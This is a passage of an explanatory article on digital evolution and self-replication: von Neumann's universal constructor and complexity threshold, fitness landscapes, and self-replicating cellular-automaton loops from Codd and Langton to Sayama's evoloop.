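# Self-replicating automata, digital evolution and genetic programming as routes to self-improving code

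## How evolution could improve programs without a designer

Digital evolution is the study of evolution inside a computer, among programs or other data instead of living things. Researchers use it to watch evolution under conditions they control and to produce software and designs that nobody has written by hand. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how complicated machines could evolve from simpler ones. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a visitor to von Neumann's group in Princeton, became the first person to run artificial evolution experiments on a computer, as Taylor and Dorin recount in *From Idea to Reality*. If programs copied themselves with occasional errors, and the better copies spread, software might keep improving without anyone designing the improvements.

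### The three conditions for evolution

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in that success. While all three hold, the population will change over the generations. The principles do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, such as DNA, or require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the population. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes a shorter list from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: replication, variation and differential fitness.

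Replication, variation and differing success each have a counterpart in a computer. Replication means copying a sequence of instructions or symbols, called the genome, from one stretch of memory to another. Variation comes from mutations, which are random changes to the genome. In Avida, a widely used platform for digital evolution experiments, a program copies its genome one instruction at a time, and the experimenter sets the probability that a random instruction replaces the correct one (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013, *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*). Differing success means that some programs end up with more copies than others, either because they copy themselves faster or because a scoring procedure picks them.

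Many of the early systems were cellular automata or close to them. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. All the cells change together in discrete time steps by the same local rule, and a cell's next state usually depends on its own state and those of its neighbours. In the simplest example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*, the grid is a single row of cells that are either on or off. Stanislaw Ulam and von Neumann invented these systems, and John Conway's Game of Life made them popular in the 1970s.

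Barricelli's world was also a row of squares, and his first version, which he worked out by hand on graph paper, shows that a very simple system can meet the three conditions. Each square was empty or held a whole number. A number *n* copied itself into the square *n* places away, to the right or left according to its sign, and when two numbers arrived at the same square, a different number went there instead. The numbers could therefore reproduce and pass on mutations, and the population adapted to its surroundings until it reached a stable state. Barricelli was still dissatisfied, because however many mutations occurred, the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". The three conditions guarantee change, but not that the change will lead to anything interesting.

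### Neutral mutations and fitness landscapes

Where evolution leads depends on what a typical mutation does. Software survives random edits more often than programmers tend to expect. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, totalling over 150,000 lines, and ran each program's own tests on the results. On average, 36.8% of the changes were neutral, meaning that the altered program still passed every test. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. In one of their examples, a sorting routine splits a list in two and sorts each part. Swapping the two lines that do the sorting changes the order of the work but not the output.

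Some of those mutants may have been broken in ways no test covered, although the proportion of mutants that passed was only weakly related to how thorough the tests were. Neutral changes can also be useful. The same researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, without using the tests that would reveal the bugs. For eight of the programs, at least one variant passed the test for its bug. But people had written all of these programs, so the experiment shows only that working programs have many working variants, not that blind changes could have produced a working program in the first place.

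Biologists picture this kind of neighbourhood as a fitness landscape, which Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, define it as a map from genomes to fitness. Two genomes are neighbours if they differ at a single position, and the height of each point is its fitness. When selection is strong and mutations are rare, a population moves only uphill. It may then get stuck at a local peak, a genome fitter than all its neighbours, even though much fitter genomes exist elsewhere.

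The biologist John Maynard Smith compared the evolution of proteins to turning WORD into GENE one letter at a time, with a real word at every step: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Ogbunugafor and Hartl (2016), in *A New Take on John Maynard Smith's Concept of Protein Space*, gave each word a fitness equal to its frequency in printed books. The four changes can happen in 24 orders, and fitness doesn't rise at every step in any of them. In simulations the population went from WORD through WORE to WERE, which is far more common than any other word in the set, and got trapped there. If all real words are equally fit, which is how *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* reads the original game, the population can reach GENE through neutral steps. So whether a lineage can get from one program to another depends on how fitness is measured as well as on which programs are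 one change apart.

Landscapes can also change. In 1800 the route from GENE to BIRD (by way of BENE, BEND and BIND) rose at every step. By 1950 biologists had made GENE such a common word that it had become a peak, and every step away from it led down.

Biologists have long disputed how often real populations get stuck like this. Wright expected landscapes to be rugged, with many local peaks. R. A. Fisher replied that a genome with many positions can change in many directions and is at a peak only if all of them lead down, so most apparent peaks should have a way up. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025) collects mixed evidence. One study took the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original SARS-CoV-2 virus from that of an Omicron variant and found no order in which every mutation improved the protein's binding to human cells. Another examined nine positions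 in an *E. coli* gene and found a highly rugged yet highly accessible landscape. Fisher's argument should favour long programs, which can change in a great many ways, but it doesn't predict how long a population will take to find the one change that leads up.

### Programs that copy themselves and programs that an outer loop copies

Systems for evolving programs fall into two families. In one, programs called digital organisms copy themselves by executing their own genomes. A program that loses its copying instructions leaves no descendants, however good it is at anything else. Fitness is implicit because it is just the reproductive success that results from the program's own behaviour.

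In the other family, the programs contain no copying instructions. The experimenter writes an outer loop that runs and scores each program, keeps the better ones, and copies altered versions of them into the next generation. Fitness is an explicit number, the program's score on a test. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding. To evolve a walking robot, a researcher might score each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls, and breed from the ones that got farthest. Genetic programming, which breeds programs in such a loop, belongs to this family.

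Thomas Ray, who built the self-copying system Tierra in the early 1990s, argued that selection by a predefined score "can never be as creative as natural selection" (quoted in Taylor's 2014 *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*). In his view, programs that are free to exploit one another develop new ways of succeeding that no experimenter would have thought to reward. Taylor accepts only part of this argument, because new kinds of exploitation can appear only if the programming language permits new kinds of interaction, and self-copying does not ensure that it will. Other researchers have argued that the designer of a virtual world always decides some part of how reproduction works, so programs can evolve "without a designer" only to a degree.

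### Degrees of guidance

A person can guide such a process by choosing what survives or by choosing what to change, and Turing (1950) described both. He proposed to write a program that simulated a child's mind, teach it, and then try other versions to see whether they learned better or worse. He compared this to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, partly because survival is a slower way to measure advantages than an intelligent person's judgment. The experimenter was also "not restricted to random mutations", since someone who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change that would cure it. The systems that researchers have built fall roughly into four degrees of guidance.

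| Degree of guidance | What copies the programs | What decides success | Where changes come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying only | The programs themselves | Copying faster or more reliably than rivals | Random errors |
| Chosen rewards | The programs themselves | Copying, plus bonuses for tasks that an experimenter picked | Random errors |
| Explicit test score | An outer loop | The score | Random mutation and recombination |
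| Language-model changes | An outer loop | Usually a score | Edits that a language model proposes |

Tierra is the standard example of a system that selects programs only through self-copying. Avida normally belongs with the systems that use chosen rewards, because a program that carries out a listed calculation receives extra processor time and so copies itself sooner. Some systems fall in between. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a program that solves its assigned problem gets to interact with other programs more often, but benefits only if it also contains working instructions for copying itself.

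Using language models also changes the source of variation. The outer loop prompts the model to modify a parent program, and the result is usually coherent code because the model has learned from enormous amounts of code written by people. A good deal of human design enters that way, even when nobody reviews the individual edits. It may also narrow the search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models repeatedly mutate programs without selection, and the programs kept returning to the same few structures. Successes further down the table are weaker evidence that programs can improve without guidance.

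### What counts as self-improvement

For programs that evolve, self-improvement means that later generations do something their ancestors could not, or do the same things better. The lineage improves, even if no single program improves itself. Two other kinds of progress are easy to confuse with this one, and the first is getting better at being copied.

In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman's group mixed the RNA of a virus with the enzyme that copies it, let the copying run, moved a sample into fresh mixture, and repeated this 74 times. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the RNA that took over had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises. It had shrunk from 4,217 nucleotides to 218, according to *Viruses and Evolution*. Shorter molecules take less time to copy, and the genes were unnecessary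 in a tube that supplied everything else. The final molecule was a success by the standard of natural selection, even though it was useless as a virus.

Faster or more robust copying does not always reduce function, though. In the experiments of Cicala and colleagues, the first self-copying programs to spread used all 32 bytes of their genome for copying, and the number of problems that the population could solve fell. Later a more compact method of copying took over and left most of the genome free, and the number of solved problems recovered and then grew. A rise in reproductive success therefore does not show by itself whether function has improved, so function has to be measured separately. This is straightforward when an experimenter has set a task, but when success depends only on self-copying, observers must decide afterwards which behaviours count as functions, and they can disagree.

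The other kind of progress is improvement in the ability to improve, or evolvability. Some biologists use the word for any capacity to generate heritable variation. Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg, quoted in *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability*, define it as the genome's ability "to produce adaptive variants". Their definition is the useful one here, because a lineage cannot improve if all its variants are worse. There is some evidence that evolvability can itself evolve. *Mutations that enhance evolvability may open doors to faster adaptation* describes an analysis of measured fitness landscapes for a bacterial protein and a yeast RNA. Both contained more mutations that improve the prospects of later mutations than randomised versions did, and simulated populations whose paths included such mutations gained more fitness. Only this kind of progress could speed up the process,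 because a lineage can gain new functions for a long time without getting better at gaining them.

### Whether the process keeps going

Von Neumann showed that machines could in principle build machines more complex than themselves. In Taylor's view, this established that complexity could grow but left open what would drive the growth. In 2014, Taylor reviewed six decades of work on evolving programs and virtual creatures and repeatedly found a burst of activity followed by a nearly stable state in which nothing fundamentally new appeared. One possible explanation is that the experiments were too small and too short. Most of the populations he surveyed had a few hundred or a few thousand members, and the largest had about 12,000. Taylor suspected a more basic problem, which was that designers had fixed in advance what an organism is and how it can affect its neighbours. Experiments have since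 grown, and Cicala and colleagues ran more than half a million programs at once. Does evolution among programs keep producing new and better functions when nobody steers it, and if not, why does it stop?

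## Von Neumann's universal constructor and the complexity threshold

At the Hixon Symposium in September 1948 and again in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann described a puzzle about machines that make machines. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. This seems necessary, because a machine that makes another machine must contain a complete description of it and rules for assembling it. Each generation of machines should then be simpler than the one before. But organisms reproduce, and over evolutionary history their descendants have become far more complicated. Von Neumann remarked that each conclusion looks obvious if one considers only machines or only organisms.

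By "complication" von Neumann meant how difficult an object's tasks are, rather than how intricate the object is. He admitted that he could not measure this and used the number of parts as a crude stand-in. His interest was partly practical. He estimated that the human brain had about 10 billion neurons, whereas ENIAC, the largest computer of the day, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he hoped that self-reproducing machines would evolve into automata complex enough to solve real scientific and engineering problems.

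### A machine that builds from a description

Von Neumann first imagined a machine floating on a lake among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Arthur Burks, the logician who edited and completed von Neumann's unfinished work, lists the kinds of parts in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969): switches and delays for computing, girders for structure, and elements that sense, move, cut and join other parts. Von Neumann wanted about a dozen simple kinds, none of which could reproduce by itself. If each part were as capable as a whole organism, there would be nothing to explain, and if the parts were atoms, the problem would become one of chemistry.

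The machine has three units:

- **A, the builder.** Given a tape that describes any machine, A collects the parts and assembles that machine. The tape is a chain of girders, with a side girder for a 1 and none for a 0.
- **B, the copier.** Given any tape, B makes a duplicate.
- **C, the controller.** C switches A and B on at the right times, attaches the duplicate tape to the new machine and cuts both loose.

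A machine like A, which can build any machine of a given class from a description, is called a universal constructor, and the name usually covers the whole assembly. In the notation of Barry McMullin, who reassessed von Neumann's work in 2000, u0 stands for A, B and C together, m for any machine, and d(m) for the tape that describes it. Then

u0 + d(m) → m + d(m)

where the arrow means "produces". The parent u0 is still there afterwards. In von Neumann's version A uses up the tape as it reads, so B has to make a spare copy first, and one more if the parent is to reproduce again.

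Self-reproduction is the case in which m is u0 itself:

u0 + d(u0) → u0 + d(u0)

The offspring has everything the parent had, including the tape. Von Neumann showed that the argument is not circular. The designs of A, B and C refer only to "any machine m", so an engineer could finish all three before writing the tape that describes them.

### Why the machine must both interpret and copy the tape

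A machine that carries its own complete plan seems to lead to an infinite regress, because a plan that is part of the machine must include a plan of itself, and so on. Von Neumann quantified this difficulty in a later version of the model, set on a grid of cells. A machine that fills a rectangle of α by β cells needs a description with one number for the state of every cell, six more numbers for its position and dimensions, and punctuation between them. This description takes up at least 2αβ + 12 cells of tape, more than twice as many as the machine has, so it cannot fit inside the machine.

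Von Neumann solved this by leaving the tape out of the description. The tape d(u0) describes only u0, and B gives the offspring its own tape by copying the symbols one by one without interpreting them. A copier of fixed size can duplicate a tape of any length, so the regress never starts. The machine therefore uses the tape twice, once as building instructions and once as a string of symbols to copy. Both uses are necessary, because copying alone would produce only more tapes, while following the instructions alone would produce an offspring with no tape, and the line would end after one generation.

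Von Neumann objected to replacing the tape with a machine that inspects its own body. He argued that probing a working machine would set off some of its parts and change what was being inspected, while an inert tape stays as it is. He also suspected that copying a machine without a description of it would lead to logical paradoxes. He was too pessimistic, at least about simple patterns. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, mention later patterns that replicate by self-inspection.

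Living cells turned out to use their genes in both ways. Rocha (2025) points out in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* that ribosomes translate genetic information into proteins, while other molecular machinery duplicates the DNA without translating it. Von Neumann proposed his scheme before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, although a 1944 experiment had already identified DNA as the carrier of heredity.

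### How offspring can become more complex than their parents

The tape can also describe extra machinery that takes no part in reproduction. If p is any such addition, then

u0 + d(u0 + p) → (u0 + p) + d(u0 + p)

The offspring has more parts than its parent, and its own offspring also include p. This growth is modest because the parent already carried the plan for p. After that first step, parent and offspring are equally complex, and any further increase must come from a change in the tape.

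The effect of a random change depends on where it falls. Damage to the body of u0 usually stops reproduction, and later generations could not inherit it anyway, because the builder works from the tape. A change to the part of the tape that describes u0 produces an altered offspring that is probably sterile. But a change to the description of p gives the offspring a different addition, p′, which it passes on to its own descendants. Von Neumann expected most random changes to be lethal, but he needed only some to be harmless to reproduction. If p′ can do more than p, the machine has a descendant more complex than itself.

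He concluded from this that there is a complexity threshold. Machines with fewer than a certain number of parts can build only simpler machines, while those above the threshold can build machines as complex as themselves or more so, and growth could become "explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts if the machines were made from one or two dozen simple kinds of part, but he had no good estimate and said that getting one would be laborious.

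*From Idea to Reality* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought that biology had confirmed von Neumann's ideas. As organisms become more complex, evolution can modify and extend the genetic instructions without having to redesign the basic biochemical machinery. In von Neumann's terms, u0 stays much the same while p grows.

### The 29-state automaton

The lake model was poorly suited to a proof because, as Burks explains, it is hard to write precise rules for parts that drift, collide and join, and the motion adds little to the logic. Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid of cells instead. Von Neumann worked on this version from autumn 1952 until late 1953 and presented it at Princeton in March 1953, but never completed the design, according to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

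The grid is a two-dimensional cellular automaton in which each square cell responds to the four cells that share an edge with it. A cell can be in any of 29 states:

| Kind of state | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | Serves as empty space and raw material |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 | Carries pulses in one of four directions |
| Confluent | 4 | Combines, delays or splits pulses |
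| Special transmission | 8 | Carries pulses that erase ordinary and confluent cells |
| Sensitised | 8 | Forms the intermediate steps from a blank cell to another kind |

Each transmission cell is either quiet or excited, so four directions need eight states. Rows of transmission cells act as wires, and together with confluent cells they make up the decoders, counters and switches of a computer. Construction also uses pulses. A short coded series turns a blank cell into the quiet element the code specifies, and a pulse from a special transmission cell turns an ordinary transmission cell back into a blank.

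To build an offspring, the machine extends an arm into empty space. The arm sweeps across the building site and sets the cells as it retreats, so that it never has to pass through what it has already built. Everything it builds stays inactive until the arm sends in a starting pulse at the end, because a half-finished machine that became active could wreck its own construction. Burks observes that moving an object on the grid means building a copy in the new place and destroying the original.

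### Size and implementation

Estimates of the machine's size differ widely, partly because von Neumann left the design incomplete and partly because they include different things. *From Idea to Reality* gives about 200,000 cells for the machine and its tape, a figure from a 1955 article by John Kemeny. Cotler and colleagues give 50,000 to 200,000 cells for the construction that Burks published and James Thatcher later completed in detail. Freitas and Merkle put the "replicating device" at many millions of cells, but elsewhere they cite a range from tens of thousands to millions of components or active cells, which covers both von Neumann's machine and a later one by Edgar Codd that needed only eight states per cell. The tape may account for much of the disagreement, since it is far longer than the machine is wide and its length depends on the encoding.

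No computer of the 1950s could have run von Neumann's constructor. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili produced the first working version in 1994, and Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* described it the following year. Von Neumann's automaton has no simple way for two wires to cross, and he had designed a bulky device to get around this. Pesavento and Nobili instead changed the rules slightly, giving the confluent cell three extra states that let signals pass straight through one another. This brought the total to 32 states and made the machine substantially smaller. Golly, an open-source program for running cellular automata, includes their replicator and a later one that works under von Neumann's own 29-state rules, so the design does not depend on the extra states.

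Pesavento's machine clearly separates the two uses of the tape, copying and interpretation. It first measures the tape by advancing its writing arm one step for every bit, then copies the tape bit by bit without interpreting it. It then reads the tape again, decoding the bits in groups of five as building instructions. In a demonstration construction that took 449,127 time steps, measuring and copying the tape took about 280,000 of them.

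### Burks's requirement and Herman's counterexample

There is no doubt that the machine works. Researchers have disagreed about which problem it solves.

Burks asked what kind of logical organisation is sufficient for an automaton to reproduce itself. He saw that this question has trivial answers. For example, in a grid where a cell turns on whenever any of its neighbours is on, a single "on" cell fills the grid with copies of itself, even though it has hardly any organisation. To exclude such cases, Burks required a self-replicator to have some minimal complexity, which he set by requiring that it also be a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Von Neumann's design meets this requirement if the constructor is combined with a universal computer, which can carry out any computation, but Pesavento notes that the constructor can build things without one.

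In 1973 Gabor Herman showed that requiring a replicator to be a universal computer and constructor does not rule out trivial self-replication. He described a cellular automaton in which a machine meets this requirement but copies itself mostly through the automaton's built-in rules, without using its computing power. In 1984 Christopher Langton dropped the requirement and asked only that a replicator both interpret and copy a stored description of itself.

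Cotler and colleagues have shown that universal computation does not guarantee self-replication, even though every general-purpose programming language allows quines, which are programs that print their own source code. They constructed a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which moving heads read and write on a row of cells. A single head can carry out any computation, but two heads that come close to each other halt. Each head also leaves an arrow in every cell it departs from, and a head that enters a cell marked by another halts too. The heads can therefore never communicate. A head can copy stretches of tape, but it cannot make a new head or recruit an existing one, so a quine in this automaton would produce another description of the copying machinery without producing a second copier.

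Cotler and colleagues use a deliberately weak definition of self-replication in their proof. A bounded pattern must go through changes over at least two time steps and produce arbitrarily many copies that go through the same changes. No pattern in their automaton meets even this definition. Because they designed the automaton as a counterexample, it shows that computation does not imply self-replication, but not how often computation occurs without it.

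Cotler and colleagues also prove that any cellular automaton able to simulate every other automaton of the same dimension, cell by cell and step by step, can host universal self-replicators, which are patterns that both copy themselves and perform any computation. Conway's Game of Life is one such automaton. The converse is false, because some reversible automata, which run equally well backwards, have universal self-replicators but cannot simulate an irreversible automaton. Universal self-replicators can also exist in one dimension. Cotler and colleagues show this by changing von Neumann's arm so that it builds offspring directly beside the parent, which keeps all the descendants within a strip of fixed height, and then treating each column of the strip as one cell with a very large number of states. The question is still open for some well-known systems, such as Rule 110, a row of two-state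 cells with an extremely simple rule. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and they conjecture that it has universal self-replicators but have not proved it.

A machine that can perform universal computation cannot necessarily reproduce, and Langton's replicators reproduce without being able to perform universal computation, so Burks was testing for an ability separate from reproduction.

### McMullin's reading

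McMullin argued in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000) that the search for a better definition of self-reproduction had missed the point. On his reading, von Neumann's problem was how machines could give rise to more complex machines, and self-reproduction was only part of the answer. Rocha agrees, and notes that von Neumann considered mere replication trivial, since crystals do something like it as they grow. Von Neumann proposed to exclude crystals by requiring that a self-reproducing system be able to undergo inheritable mutations. If we accept this reading, the spreading "on" cell poses no difficulty, because it doesn't solve von Neumann's problem: it reproduces, but its descendants are no more complex than it is.

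The lectures fit McMullin's reading much better than Burks's. In the last of the Illinois series, von Neumann poses the puzzle about complexity first, then introduces the self-reproducing machine to resolve it. Burks's reading has some support in the unfinished manuscript on the grid version, where von Neumann listed five questions, the last two being self-reproduction and evolution. He promised a full answer on self-reproduction but only a limited one on evolution, because he had no clear definition of a more "efficient" automaton. The part he worked out rigorously is therefore the part Burks described.

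McMullin pictured the result as a graph in which each point is a machine and an arrow runs from each machine to any machine it can build. The original worry was that every arrow leads to a simpler machine. A self-replicator has an arrow back to itself, which at least prevents decline. Von Neumann's design gives a family of self-replicators, one for every possible addition p, from nothing to machinery of any complexity. All share the same u0 and tape language. A mutation in the description of p connects one member to another, and since u0 is intact in both, both can reproduce. A lineage could in principle travel from the simplest member to very complex ones without passing through a machine that cannot reproduce.

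How easily mutation can turn one machine into another depends on the encoding. In von Neumann's grid version, the tape gives the height and width of a rectangle and then lists the state of each cell in order. Altering one listed state changes one cell, but altering the height puts the states that follow in the wrong places and scrambles the machine. Single errors can therefore fill in blank cells inside the rectangle, but enlarging it takes several coordinated changes or a different tape language.

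### Whether evolution would take these paths

The graph has paths that lead down in complexity as well as up, and von Neumann's argument gives no reason to expect machines to follow the upward ones. Selection might well favour the downward ones. In Pesavento's machine, every additional bit of tape takes time to measure and copy, so a mutant that lost p would finish reproducing sooner, much as Spiegelman's RNA copied faster once it had lost its genes. For complexity to grow, p has to help a machine reproduce by more than the extra tape slows it down, and p has no useful function in von Neumann's design.

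Von Neumann noted that independent automata on the same grid would come into conflict, and that such conflicts drive natural selection. He also suggested that a machine might rewrite its own tape based on experience, but he developed neither idea. The first runs into a serious difficulty, because natural selection requires the machines to compete, and his can reproduce only in quiet, empty surroundings. When a machine's arm meets another active machine, the result is what he called "unforeseeable malfunctions".

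They are just as vulnerable to faults of their own. Pesavento considers them poor models of living things because they are rigidly deterministic and cannot tolerate errors, and *From Idea to Reality* adds that the design cannot repair itself. Von Neumann calculated that if the failure of any one neuron were fatal, a brain with 10 billion neurons, each firing ten times a second, would need an error rate of about one in 2 × 10²⁰ firings to survive for 60 years. He doubted that neurons were anywhere near that reliable, and concluded that organisms must be able to keep working despite errors.

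Rocha replies that the brittleness comes from the implementation, not from the scheme of builder, copier and controller. Cells follow the same scheme and are robust, partly because the genetic code is redundant. It has 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids, so many copying errors make no difference. An engineer could add similar redundancy to an artificial constructor. This is a fair defence of the logic, but the robust examples are all living cells, and von Neumann's proof doesn't show how to build a machine like them. Rocha also acknowledges that redundancy protects the messages but not the code itself. A change in what the words mean would damage almost everything built from them, so the builder has to stay nearly fixed while the rest evolves.

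Later researchers mostly avoided the problem by moving the builder out of the organism. Cotler and colleagues point out that in Tierra and similar systems, the virtual computer decodes and executes the instructions, and the programs mainly copy their own descriptions. Such a replicator can be very short, and mutations can neither damage nor improve the machinery that interprets it.

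## Self-replicating loops in cellular automata

Von Neumann's machine was enormous because it could build any machine, including itself. Later researchers looked for a self-replicator small enough to run, first by simplifying the cells and then by giving up the ability to build other machines. This led to loops of a few dozen cells and, in the late 1990s, to loops that evolve by natural selection inside a cellular automaton.

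### From 29 states to 8

Von Neumann's wires took up 16 of his 29 states because each wire cell had a direction. Edgar Codd, in doctoral research published in 1968, needed only eight states because his wire cells had no direction. His wire, or data path, is a row of "core" cells in state 1 with "sheath" cells in state 2 along both sides. A signal occupies two core positions, with a signal state such as 7 in front and a 0 behind it. At each step the core cell ahead of the 7 becomes a 7, the 7 becomes a 0, and the 0 becomes core again. The signal moves one cell per step, and the trailing 0 keeps it from going backwards. Where a path branches, a copy of the signal goes down each branch.

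Although Codd's self-replicator used fewer states per cell than von Neumann's, Sipper (1998), in *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication*, puts its size at about 100 million cells, hundreds of times the usual estimates for von Neumann's. Nobody built the whole machine until 2009.

Langton (1984) pointed out in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* that requiring universal construction excludes every natural organism, since none is known to be capable of it, and the first self-replicating molecules almost certainly were not. But he also wanted to exclude patterns that the rules of the grid copy by themselves, such as the spreading "on" cell that Burks had ruled out. He therefore required the replicator to direct its own copying, but let it use the rules of the grid, much as molecules use chemistry.

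### How Langton's loop copies itself

Codd's clock was a small component made from a data path bent into a closed loop, with a branch leading off it. A signal in the loop circulates indefinitely and sends a copy of itself down the branch on every lap. Langton saw that such a loop could store a program without a tape, and so without the machinery for moving along a tape, reading it and decoding it.

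The difficulty was fitting the program in. With Codd's signals it takes six cells of program to lengthen a path by one cell, so a loop cannot hold the plan for another loop of its own size. Langton made the loop square and stored the instructions for only one side and one corner, which the loop uses four times. This was still too long, so he rewrote the rules of the automaton to make each signal do more. A "7 0" signal now lengthens the path by itself, where Codd needed a "6 0" as well, and two "4 0" signals turn it left, where Codd needed four signals. The finished program is six "7 0" signals followed by two "4 0" signals, and replication runs as follows:

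1. The signals circulate counterclockwise. At the junction where an arm leaves the loop, each one splits into two copies. One continues round the loop and the other travels down the arm.
2. At the tip of the arm, each "7 0" adds one cell, and the pair of "4 0" signals makes a left turn. By step 35 the arm has turned its first corner.
3. The same instructions arrive again and again, adding a side and a corner about every 35 steps. By step 124 the arm has turned three times, run into its own side and fused with it, closing a new square.
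4. Signals collide at the new junction and produce two others. One, in state 5, travels back towards the parent and removes the connecting arm. The other, in state 6, enters the offspring and breaks through its sheath at a corner to start a new arm. The instructions already inside the offspring keep circulating there as its genome.
5. At step 151 the offspring is identical to the parent at step 0. The parent has started another arm, a quarter turn counterclockwise from the first.

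The loop therefore uses its genome in both ways that von Neumann's machine used its tape. It interprets the signals at the tip of the arm and copies them at the junction.

A loop on an empty grid produces four offspring, but most of its descendants have room for only one or two. If the next site is occupied, the loop withdraws its arm and seals off the exit. The seal then erases the circulating signals one by one. Langton compared the colony to a coral reef, with a living fringe around a growing core of empty loops.

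### Smaller loops

Langton's loop has 86 cells, but others soon found that most of them were unnecessary. John Byl removed the inner sheath in 1989. James Reggia, Hui-Hsien Chou and others removed the whole sheath in 1993, although Codd had thought it essential for telling left from right. In the version closest to Langton's, a cap of special cells at the tip of the arm distinguishes left from right instead. This loop has 32 cells and runs the same eight-instruction program in about the same time. The smallest loop in the series, often called the Chou-Reggia loop, has five cells. The figures below come from Reggia, Chou and Lohn (1998), in *Cellular Automata Models of Self-Replicating Systems*.

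| Loop | States per cell | Cells | Steps to replicate | Rules used in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langton (1984) | 8 | 86 | 151 | 181 |
| Byl (1989) | 6 | 12 | 26 | 140 |
| Chou-Reggia (1993) | 6 | 5 | 17 | 58 |

Reggia and his colleagues count steps until the copy is finished and the parent has returned to its starting state. Other counts are a step or two lower, such as the 25 steps that Cotler and colleagues give for Byl's loop.

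The rule tables shrank along with the loops, so the designers were not just moving complexity from the loop into the rules. Even so, it is hard to tell how much of a five-cell loop's replication is due to the loop and how much to the grid. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, doubt that the smallest loops are any less trivial than patterns the grid copies passively. In their view, the loops seem complex mainly to people who know how their designers arrived at them.

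### Two criteria for non-trivial self-reproduction

Sayama and Nehaniv compare Langton's test, which requires a system to both interpret and copy its instructions, with von Neumann's, which requires it to be capable of heritable mutation as well as replication. Each test admits some systems that the other excludes. For example, a machine that reproduces by inspecting its own body has no separate instructions, so it fails Langton's test but can pass von Neumann's.

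Langton's loop meets only Langton's own criterion. Every offspring is an exact copy, and nothing in the system alters the circulating signals without breaking the loop. The rules cover little beyond the situations that arise in normal replication. Loops regularly disturb each other only by crowding, which erases the genome instead of changing it.

Passing von Neumann's test doesn't guarantee evolution either. His own constructor has no source of variation. In 2011 Yinusa and Nehaniv edited its tape by hand and showed that some changes were lethal, others were neutral and heritable, and others produced a lineage of greater complexity. This confirmed von Neumann's argument that mutations can lead to greater complexity, but the researchers had to choose the mutations.

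### Loops that die and loops that mutate

Hiroki Sayama turned Langton's loop into an evolving system in two stages. In 1998 he added a ninth state that dissolves whatever it touches. When a loop runs out of room, this state appears and spreads through the connected cells until the loop is gone. This "structurally dissolvable self-reproducing loop" leaves empty space when it dissolves, so a finite grid can support one generation after another. But the loops did not evolve, because the replication rules still handled only the standard sequence of events.

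Sayama then revised the rules so that loops could keep replicating in many irregular situations and would dissolve where no rule applied. He described the result, the evoloop, in *A new structurally dissolvable self-reproducing loop evolving in a simple cellular automata space* (Sayama, 1999). When evoloops collide during replication, the collision often changes the order or number of signals that reach the offspring. This reverses the usual order of mutation, because a disturbance to the body changes the genome. Some of the altered loops can still reproduce, and they pass the change on.

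The program that runs the evoloop only updates cells. It contains no mutation rate, fitness score or definition of an individual. It is deterministic, so the same starting pattern always leads to the same evolutionary history. The loops are self-reproducers of von Neumann's kind, and they evolve by natural selection. Sayama and Nehaniv call the evoloop the first system in which this happened.

The loops nearly always evolved to become smaller. Researchers measure a loop's size by the number of "7" genes in its genome, which sets the length of its sides. Smaller loops finish copying themselves sooner and need less room, so the population moved step by step to size 4. This is the smallest size that can reproduce, because a genome of size 3 has no room for the necessary genes. In *Emergent Evolutionary Dynamics of Self-Reproducing Cellular Automata* (Salzberg, 2003), Chris Salzberg summed up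 the view at the time that evolution essentially stopped once the loops reached the smallest size.

### The 2004 reanalysis

That view rested on classifying loops by size alone. Salzberg, Antony and Sayama (2004), in *Complex Genetic Evolution of Self-Replicating Loops*, recorded every birth and death and the full genome of each newborn. They wrote G for a gene that extends the arm, T for one of the two turning genes and C for a core cell that serves as filler. A viable genome of size *n* has *n* Gs, two Ts and *n* − 2 Cs. At size 4, all working genomes have their genes in the order GGTTGG and differ only in where the two Cs fall. A C cannot come first, or between the second T and the G after it, which leaves five possible places. The two Cs can fall in these places, together or apart, in 15 ways, and all 15 genomes replicate.

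In general, *n* − 2 Cs can go into *n* + 1 places, so the number of viable genomes is the binomial coefficient C(2*n* − 2, *n* − 2). This gives 210 at size 6 and 2,203,961,430 at size 18. Salzberg and his colleagues confirmed by simulation that all genomes up to size 9 replicate, although some do so only once in their lifetime and never form a colony.

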